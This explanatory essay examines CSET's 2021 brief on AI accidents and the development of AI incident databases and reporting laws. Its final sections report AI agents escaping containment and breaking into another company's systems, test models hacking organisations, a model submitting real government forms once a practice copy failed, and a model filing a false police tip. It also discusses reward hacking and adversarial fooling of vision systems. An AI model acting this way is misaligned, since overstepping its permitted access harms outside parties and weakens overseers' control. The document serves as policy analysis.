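# CSET's 2021 brief "AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat" and the sharing of AI incident reports

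## What the brief argued and what it meant by an AI accident

*AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* is a policy brief by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, published in July 2021 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Arnold was a research fellow there and Toner was the director of strategy. They explained to US policymakers how AI systems can cause serious unintended harm, named the conditions that make such harm more likely, and proposed four actions for the federal government. The brief came out sixteen months before ChatGPT, and the systems they had in mind were mostly image recognisers, recommendation algorithms and software that might soon steer cars, dispatch electricity or aim weapons.

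The brief uses "AI accident" to mean unintended harm from the failure of an AI system. It contrasts accidents with misuse, where someone deliberately uses AI for a harmful end, such as an attack with swarms of drones or a government's use of algorithms to discriminate by race or ideology. The brief contains no formal definition, but it cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which defines an accident as a case where a designer has some objective in mind, perhaps only loosely stated, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe quote this definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024).

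A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In one of the brief's scenarios, which is based on a famous near miss, missile-defence software mistakes glare on the horizon for a missile launch. In 1983 Soviet early-warning computers reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false.

### Three types of failure

Arnold and Toner sort failures into three types, a scheme they credit to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They illustrate the types with twelve short fictional scenarios.

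A robustness failure occurs when a system malfunctions because it receives unusual or unexpected inputs. The usual cause is "distributional shift", in which the data a system receives in use differ, perhaps subtly, from the data it was trained on. In the brief's scenario, a company called IntelliMotor trains its driverless taxis to slow down when they detect a human face close to the windshield. The taxis brake when engineers step in front of them at speed on the test range, and the company sends the update to all its vehicles on the road. Several cities then cover their buses with advertisements for a Bruce Springsteen tour. The taxis mistake the printed face for a pedestrian, stop abruptly near buses, and cause thousands of collisions.

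The real event was much milder. In 2018, a facial recognition system in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook a picture of the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu on the side of a bus for Dong herself crossing against a red light (Tang, 2018, *AI Mistakes Bus-Side Ad for Famous CEO, Charges Her With Jaywalking*). The endnote also cites a driver's tweet about a car that kept braking for a picture of a person. The fictional scenario adds scale, since every taxi runs the same software and acts on its mistake at the same time. Toner told the magazine National Defense that robustness was a top concern for the military in particular (Tadjdeh, *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong*).

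In a specification failure, the system works, but towards a goal subtly different from the one its designers intended. Arnold and Toner cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI to a genie that grants a wish exactly as spoken, whatever the person meant. Their example is a chip factory whose managers tell an optimising program to minimise unplanned outages on the packaging line. The program sends odd commands to the six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million, and they overheat and melt down. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it has no unplanned outages. Researchers use the term reward hacking for cases like this, where a system meets its objective as written but not the purpose behind it.

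The factory story draws on two sources. One is a program by Tom Murphy VII that learned to play Nintendo games by treating rising numbers in the console's memory as progress. A reader's comment under Hackaday's *Teaching a Computer to Play Mario Seemingly Through Voodoo* (2013) quotes Murphy's caption on its attempt at Tetris: "Death is imminent, so playfun pauses the game". The program never resumed play. The other source is a deliberate attack on a German steel mill that caused massive damage to a blast furnace. PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to ‘Massive’ Real World Damage* reports that hackers entered through the office network and worked their way to the furnace controls. Neither source shows a program causing physical damage by taking its goal too literally. The story also depends on the program using only schematics and sensor readings to exploit a mechanical flaw that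 nobody at the factory knew about.

Assurance failures occur when people cannot adequately monitor or control a system while it runs. Modern models have too many possible behaviours for exhaustive testing, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. Operators also stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. In the brief's scenario, New York hospitals use a program called Routr to spread emergency calls during a bad flu season. It works very well through November and December, but on 1 January it starts sending ambulances from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and patients die in the traffic outside. The human dispatchers saw this happening but didn't intervene because, as one of them explains afterwards, "We just figured the AI knew what it was doing."

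No single event inspired this one. The endnote lists an article on how navigation apps worsen traffic and Scharre's 2016 report on weapons that would choose their own targets, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Later work at CSET suggests that such trust depends heavily on the organisation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, depending on doctrine, training and procedure.

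The types overlap. Whatever went wrong inside Routr at the turn of the year may have been a robustness failure, and letting it continue was an assurance failure. When CSET's researchers applied the scheme to 100 real cases from the public AI Incident Database, they often could not settle on one label. The counts in the database's *CSETv0* are 45 for specification, 35 for robustness, 16 for assurance and 22 for unknown or unclear, which add up to more than 100.

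Arnold and Toner also name five conditions that make severe accidents more likely:

- Competitive pressure, which tempts companies and armed forces to deploy faulty systems or cut corners on testing.
- System complexity, where one component's error spreads through others in ways that are hard to trace.
- Speed beyond human intervention, so that the harm is done before an operator knows there is a problem.
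- Untrained or distracted users, who trust a simple interface too much or stop paying attention after months of routine.
- Many copies of one system, because a flaw in a shared model can crash any car in the fleet.

### The argument and its weak points

The brief's case for government action has four premises: machine learning fails unpredictably, it is entering critical systems, technical progress and market pressure will not make it safe enough, and policy can reduce the risk.

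There was good evidence in 2021 that machine learning fails unpredictably. Researchers had made leading vision systems miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. The underlying reason, according to a companion CSET paper, is that engineers can validate an aircraft's control system and guarantee a very low chance of failure, but have no similar guarantee for a learned model. Calling failures unpredictable can mislead, though. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and calls it a misconception that these were freak events, since the hazards were well known beforehand and organisations failed to act on them. Arnold and Toner acknowledge in passing that people sometimes brush known risks aside. A failure can be unpredictable in its details and still come from a hazard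 that people could have foreseen. Nobody at IntelliMotor could have predicted the Springsteen poster, but anyone there could have pointed out that streets are full of pictures of faces and that the test range had none.

The spread of AI into critical systems was mostly a forecast. Arnold and Toner acknowledged that AI had so far been used mainly in lower-stakes applications such as newsfeeds, advertising and speech recognition. They expected competition to push it beyond these, and flawed early versions to stay in use, much as airlines and federal agencies still depend on COBOL, a programming language from 1960. McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, describes 100 coded incidents as the basis for the brief, and these seem to reflect that early stage. CSET's coders rated the harm negligible in 46 cases and severe in six. Ten cases affected transportation and four affected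 healthcare.

The brief does not estimate how likely a disaster on the scale of its scenarios is. Arnold and Toner say that the exact events may never happen and that readers should expect many like them, but they give no number. A scenario can show that a chain of events is coherent, but not how often it will run to its end. A vivid scenario, such as the missile story that ends with a Chinese retaliatory strike, may well make readers overestimate the odds. The coded incidents cannot supply an estimate either. Volunteers chose which cases to submit, and McGregor warns that these come mostly from the English-speaking world. There is also no count of how often similar systems ran without trouble.

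The brief's least supported claim is that better technology and consumer pressure will not be enough. Arnold and Toner state it in one sentence, without a source. Their best evidence for it appears elsewhere in the brief, in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, which did not use machine learning. Boeing developed the aircraft in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed hundreds of people. Kroll and colleagues add that business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem, and that the company told regulators the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The market punished Boeing only after the crashes. The case shows that competition can work against safety, but not that it usually does. Arnold and Toner also acknowledge that a few sensitive industries may keep AI out for some time.

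The brief argues by analogy that policy can reduce the risk. The government keeps a database of aviation accidents, companies exchange warnings about cyber threats, and federal research money helped produce modern encryption and the sensors in airbags. These are reasonable precedents, but good reporting evidently does not protect passengers from every commercial decision. The 737 MAX came from the industry that serves as the model for accident reporting, and it had passed certification.

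### When someone wants the system to fail

One of the twelve scenarios is hard to call an accident, because insurgents deliberately trick the AI system. The US Air Force builds Elendil, a program that identifies enemy vehicles in drone footage. Insurgents steal the code from a contractor's server and use it to design painted patterns that Elendil will reliably classify as "enemy" or "non-enemy". They paint the "non-enemy" pattern on their own vehicles and the "enemy" pattern on parked school buses. The next morning, analysts order strikes based on Elendil's alerts, killing 140 schoolchildren, while the insurgent leader escapes.

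Arnold and Toner place this under robustness. Yet the insurgents wanted exactly this malfunction, so it is an accident only if their intentions do not count. Under CSET's coding rules, an incident is deliberate or expected if the system behaved more or less as expected from the point of view of at least one responsible party, meaning a party with operational control. The insurgents had a copy of the code but no control over Elendil. The Air Force had control and did not expect the result, so the deaths count as an accident under those rules.

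The rule is consistent and also practical, because a vision system that paint cannot fool is safer whether the strange input comes from an enemy or from the weather. But it hides the fact that an attacker, unlike the weather, looks for weak spots, so a system's good record in ordinary use is weak evidence of how it will perform under attack. The theft from the contractor's server was an ordinary computer security failure, which none of the three types covers. Anyone who collects reports of AI accidents has to decide whether to include such attacks, and the decision affects many cases. In MIT's *Incident Overview*, a later tally of reported incidents, malicious actors are the largest category, followed by system failures.

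### Structure and blame

A broader objection is that dividing harms into accidents and misuse draws attention away from their causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) had made this case in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a Lawfare article. They argued that both categories focus on the last step before the harm, when a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved, although the causal chain is often much longer. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. They proposed a third, "structural" perspective from which to examine how technology shapes people's incentives and how incentives shape technology.

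The brief's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that function off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. Raji and Dobbe discuss the findings on the same crash from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator. Uber's managers could check afterwards whether their test drivers had been watching the road, but they rarely did. The board named the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the cause. *Machine Failing* (2024) extends the point to the armed forces. It criticises studies of military accidents for starting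 only once a system is in the field, after the critical safety decisions have been made during acquisition and development.

The AI researcher David Krueger made the complaint in moral terms. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that, for AI catastrophes that could end humanity, "accident" absolves developers who should have known better, while "misuse" suggests a villain. He thought most of the danger comes from people willing to run some risk for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes them. Several readers disagreed that "accident" removes blame. Rohin Shah replied that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, and that "structural" sounds more like an excuse, as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned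 plenty of blame. They seem right about ordinary usage, but Krueger's stronger point still holds. Talk of accidents invites the answer that developers should be more careful, when incentives may push all of them to be less careful.

Arnold and Toner have a partial defence. Competitive pressure comes first in their list of risk factors, and they describe leaders who deploy fragile systems because rivals will. That is a structural cause in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. But the remedies in the brief hardly touch it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look to regulation and legal liability to change what companies stand to gain from a gamble. Apart from the possibility of compulsory disclosure, Arnold and Toner's proposals are about knowledge, tools and cooperation:

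1. The government should help the private sector share information about accidents and near misses, for example through a central repository of reports, with confidentiality protections, common reporting standards or even mandatory disclosure of some incidents.
2. It should invest in AI safety research, which received almost none of the billions that government and industry were spending on AI research and development.
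3. It should pay for standards and testing capacity, beginning with a National AI Testbed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where developers could stress-test their systems.
4. It should work across borders through research alliances and international bodies, and possibly with China, which faces the same accident risks.

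## Sharing reports of accidents and near misses

A shared report prevents an accident only if someone notices and records a failure, someone works out why it happened and passes the finding on, and other developers then change their own systems. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) gives the example of an engineer building image recognition for a self-driving car. The engineer searches a database of past failures, finds the Ningbo case, and adds pictures of people to the car's safety tests. A similar search might have prevented IntelliMotor's collisions, but its engineers would have had to run it and recognize that a jaywalking camera's failure was relevant to their braking system.

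Arnold and Toner devoted one paragraph to the idea and named two models for the government's repository. One was the aviation database of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which describes the circumstances of each accident and includes the investigators' report once it is finished. The other was the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a body through which companies and government exchange information on cyber threats.

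The brief's options for getting companies to take part, from confidentiality to compulsory disclosure, serve goals that are hard to combine. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting in nine US industries and separated learning from failures, which confidentiality helps, from holding companies to account, which compulsory disclosure helps. They found few systems that pursue both goals, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer reports. Wei and Heim suggest that each goal may need its own system, a choice that Arnold and Toner did not discuss.

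### Near misses and the aviation model

Near misses, which Arnold and Toner also wanted reported, are far more common than accidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. But because near misses cause no harm, outsiders seldom hear of them unless someone involved reports them.

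The brief does not mention aviation's separate system for confidential reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics have been able to send it accounts of unsafe events since 1975. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs the system for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes details that identify the reporter, and the FAA, with certain exceptions, cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The FAA also involved the industry early in the system's design. NASA has received more than two million reports.

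The protection matters because the person who knows most about a near miss is often the person who made the mistake. The research that Wei and Heim reviewed found that fear of exposure and reprisal is a main reason people keep quiet. Arnold and Toner had in mind confidentiality for companies' commercial secrets, which would do little for an engineer who is afraid of losing a job.

Good protection is not enough to make companies take part, however. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for trains and had NASA run the new system, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI version would also struggle to attract companies. Developers compete fiercely and guard details of their models and training data. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, but the AI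 industry has almost no unions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

### The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor

A private repository, the AI Incident Database, already existed when the brief appeared. McGregor, a machine learning engineer, started it as a spreadsheet in 2018. Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation funded by technology companies, launched it publicly in November 2020, eight months before the brief. Partnership on AI's launch post, *When AI Systems Fail*, thanks Arnold and three CSET colleagues for contributing lists of incidents. The brief cites only the database for its statement that AI accidents "are already happening". Arnold and Toner did not explain how a government repository would relate to this existing one.

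The database's editors define an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. The definition includes "alleged" because the editors record what published sources claim and do not rule on every fact, as Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. The founders avoided the word "accident" because it leaves out intended harm, according to NIST's *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), a set of workshop slides. Fraud with a deepfake is therefore an incident, but not an accident in the brief's sense.

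Anyone can submit a link to a published report. Editors review it and add it to an existing incident or open a new one with its own number. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18 reports at launch. A weakness that has not yet led to an event does not qualify as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of such "issues" that had built up in the review queue within two years.

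The collection held just over 1,000 reports at launch. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives a total of more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents. Atherton (2025) noted in *AI Incident Roundup* that incident numbers had reached 1253 by October 2025, and the NIST slides give a total of 6,173 reports by May 2026.

CSET's researchers have tried to make incident reports easier to analyse by classifying them. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently coded each incident for the second edition of the classification, and colleagues reviewed the results. The work is slow, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any single classification to the whole database.

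The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, launched its own monitor in 2023. It uses software to search the web for news of AI incidents and classify them. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is a "hazard". If one of the brief's taxis braked for a poster and the car behind stopped just in time, the event would be an incident in the AI Incident Database but a hazard in the OECD's monitor, so the two totals are not comparable. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out plans to add public submissions and court rulings to the news articles.

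### What the counts can show

These totals are hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) explains that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often each use goes wrong, and how readily people notice and report harm. News coverage also favours sudden, dramatic events over slow or widely spread harm. Even so, journalists often treat the totals as a measure of danger. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total.

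Mengesha, McGregor and colleagues tested this on US conversations in which people sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case was left for 2024 and three for 2025.

They then made their own estimate, from company statements and usage data, that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore went up, while the share of conversations that went wrong fell from about 60% to a third. These figures are rough because the researchers applied OpenAI's numbers for ChatGPT to every chatbot. Under their model, the probability that use had grown while the risk per conversation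 had fallen was only 59%.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET brief (Hoffmann, 2025), takes the surge in incidents as a sign that current ways of preventing harm may be falling short, but the surge alone cannot establish that. A well-documented entry can show that a certain kind of failure has happened at least once, and sometimes how. That is enough for an engineer writing a safety test, but not for an official trying to find out whether AI is getting safer. Official systems that rely on voluntary reports have the same limit. NASA warns that reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot be used to estimate how often events occur, as *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out.

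### CSET's later proposals

Between 2023 and 2025, CSET's researchers expanded the brief's single paragraph into something closer to a design. They began by defining harm, which the brief had not done. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, published in July 2023, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. It also separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm. These distinctions let researchers include near misses without counting them as injuries.

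In the same year, Frase and Dixon warned in *AI Incident Collection* that collecting data does not by itself improve safety. Collectors need a clear purpose, precise rules on what to report and when, enough money, and people with defined responsibilities. They cite a 1970 US law that made banks report every transaction of more than $10,000 on a highly structured form. Criminals found ways to move money without triggering a report. A later law added the suspicious activity report, which has room for free text and categories that officials update as new schemes appear. These reports are harder to analyse but much better at catching new kinds of crime. Arnold and Toner had called for common standards without mentioning this trade-off. A rigid form for AI accidents would probably miss the unfamiliar failures that worried them most.

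Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed three channels. Mandatory reporting would legally require companies to report certain incidents. Voluntary reporting would let organisations and individuals choose to report others, and citizen reporting would let the public, journalists and watchdogs report incidents they had witnessed or experienced. Arnold and Toner had offered mandatory reporting as one option among several, but Dixon and Frase wanted all three channels to operate together, under minimum requirements set by the federal government.

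"AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat" takes its main evidence against relying on voluntary reporting from hospitals. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. Part of this gap may exist because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, but a difference of more than sixtyfold suggests that hospitals also left many events unreported.

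Dixon and Frase also called for an independent agency to investigate serious AI incidents, and for automatic recorders like those on aircraft. The agency would fill a gap in Arnold and Toner's proposal, which was modeled on the NTSB's database but left out its investigators, who find out why a crash happened and recommend changes. Without investigators, a repository of AI accidents would contain mostly what companies chose to report about themselves.

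The last proposal in the series, *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), lists what a mandatory report should contain: the type and severity of the harm, the technical and human factors behind it, documentation of the model and its data, the setting, the people affected, the safeguards in place and the response. Companies would also have to report near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty intersection. Reporting unsafe conditions that have not yet led to any event would stay voluntary.

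Compulsory reporting of near misses would be hard to enforce. Often only the company knows that one happened, and an operator of self-driving taxis would have to decide which of its cars' many small errors nearly hurt someone. Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree such reports should not lead to punishment.

### Does sharing prevent repeat failures?

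All these proposals assume that shared reports lead to fewer accidents. The usual evidence is aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. McGregor attributes this partly to the industry's habit of studying its own failures. But safety systems and training also improved over the same period, so the figure doesn't measure how much reporting contributed.

Dixon and Frase give a more direct example from New York, where officials used hospital reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Such events fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, though with numbers this small, a one-year change could easily be due to chance.

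The most careful measurement in this literature is a study of data breaches by Kesari (2023), cited by Wei and Heim. It found that laws requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole. Wei and Heim suggest that the reporting laws may have worked by deterring unsafe practices. If so, companies became more careful because they would have to report breaches, rather than because they learned from one another. That would be stronger evidence for mandatory disclosure than for a shared collection of incident reports.

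There is even less evidence for AI. Wei and Heim note that public databases often lack the information engineers would need, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not industry. A news story can say that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but it rarely explains what in the training or design caused it. In older industries, after an accident is reported, investigators look for causes, someone designs a fix, and someone checks that it works. Wei and Heim judge that this cycle is not yet mature in AI.

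The nine industries that Wei and Heim compare are nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Eight of them have reporting systems beyond independent databases. Several reporting channels usually capture more incidents than one does. The FAA's systems, which take reports from more than ten sources, capture an estimated 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Reporting rules also have to be precise. When US requirements on safety defects were vague, carmakers denied that problems were related to safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same issues the regulator had raised. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting, so their comparison is a better guide to how such systems work than to how often they succeed. The railroads are a useful example because a respected design failed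 in that new setting.

### Why companies and governments have held back

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would build and share their own collections. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (June 2026), he acknowledges that this has not happened as hoped. He points to the database's influence on research, journalism and international standards. He also says its work has helped thousands of people build safer systems, but he gives no example of a company changing a product because of it.

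Companies know more than anyone else about their own failures, but McGregor thinks liability keeps them quiet. An honest account of how a product hurt someone could help a plaintiff, and a court may order the company to hand it over. The risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without using the word "harm".

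Governments face a political obstacle to collecting reports of AI accidents. Officials have long collected and published security flaws in software, and most people accept that this benefits both companies and the public. But a government list of harms caused by AI products would expose powerful companies to lawsuits. There is no tradition of tracking harms from software in this way, and even the Consumer Product Safety Commission still faces challenges to its authority to collect data on dangerous household goods.

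McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into new engineering requirements without creating records that increase liability. This could stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but it would do little for competitors. McGregor founded the database because companies kept making mistakes that others had already made.

He advises governments to collect reports of security incidents first and other harms later. That is politically realistic, but it would delay the collection of reports on most of the accidents the brief describes. For example, officials would record the theft of the Air Force's targeting code long before they recorded a taxi braking for a poster.

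McGregor also wants the AI industry to adopt aviation's blameless culture, in which people treat a first failure as a chance to learn. Aviation supports that culture with a rule that the FAA generally will not use ASRS reports against the people who submit them. Private plaintiffs have made no similar commitment, so an AI company that records what went wrong also has to worry that they will use the record against it.

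## From voluntary sharing to duties to report

Arnold and Toner mentioned compulsory disclosure only as a possibility. Since then, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require some AI companies to report some incidents. These laws cover only part of what the brief called AI accidents, and California's did not apply to the most prominent AI failure of 2026.

In June 2021, shortly before the brief was published, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US federal regulator of car safety, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order would have covered the collisions in the brief's taxi scenario, but not a taxi that braked for a poster and hit nothing.

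### What the laws require

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2026 in the original timetable |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
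| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so near misses do not count.

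Article 73 applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for dispatching ambulances, so the deaths in the brief's Routr scenario would have to be reported in Europe. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will have little effect until those rules apply.

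Since August 2025, the Act has separately required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which it defines by the amount of computation used to train their models. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

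- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

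A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the fourth event can occur without harming anyone, so it is the only one the law covers that resembles a near miss. It is narrow because the model has to deceive its own developer.

The Office of Emergency Services also takes reports from the public, which resembles the citizen channel that CSET's researchers later proposed. Companies' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymised yearly summaries. The brief suggested this kind of confidentiality, but it means that engineers at other companies will see only the summaries, which may well leave out the details needed to write a safety test.

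SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York shortens California's 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could in principle find incidents that a company had missed or not disclosed, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

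### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI escaped their containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that OpenAI called this a "significant security incident". OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident, held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and published a full technical report on 26 August. These details appear in a letter to the rival developer Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas.

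Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's wording, because nobody was reported dead or injured, and agents that attack an outside company have not necessarily deceived their own developer.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's choice of a narrower law. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047. It would have required reports within 72 hours when a model autonomously did something no user had asked for and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The break-in might well have qualified, although OpenAI could have disputed how much it increased the risk.

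Europe's position is less clear. A break-in by a model seems to fit the code of practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but the model in this case was an internal research model, and the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the European market. This is a reading of the text, not a regulator's ruling.

### Incidents that Anthropic found late

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing. In August it found a fourth case, which dated from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

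Casar's office wanted to know whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company involved in the evaluations, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic's reply to a first letter had not answered the question, so the office asked again. Casar, a member of Congress, was requesting by letter information that an accident investigator could have demanded on the first day.

More cases followed in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

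The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form as though it might have information about a killing. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to officers.

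Neither case appears to meet SB 53's definition, since nobody died or was injured and neither involved a catastrophe or deception of Anthropic. They do not look like serious incidents under the EU's definition either. These are readings of the laws, and no authority is on record as having ruled on them. In the brief's terms, the tip was a near miss, because detectives might have spent time on a false lead and raised a family's hopes if the site had forwarded it.

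The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the fake tip. Most of that time passed before Anthropic knew about it. By Hoefer's account, the company detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, so it took about ten weeks to detect the tip and another one or two to report it. California's 15 days run from discovery, so Anthropic would probably have met that deadline. It would have missed New York's 72 hours, but meeting that deadline would have informed the police only a week or so sooner.

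The same is true of the January break-in, which Anthropic did not discover for about seven months. Short reporting deadlines do little to prevent such delays unless companies must also monitor what their models do. The deadlines may even give a company a reason not to look closely for incidents.

### Washington's demand for disclosure

The October cases changed the federal government's approach within days. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force the Trump administration had just set up, said that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Its statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional."

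Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. It is hard to call it a law, though, because the statement referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading laboratories and did not define an incident or set a deadline in hours or a penalty. Curi and colleagues note that it left enforcement unclear. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

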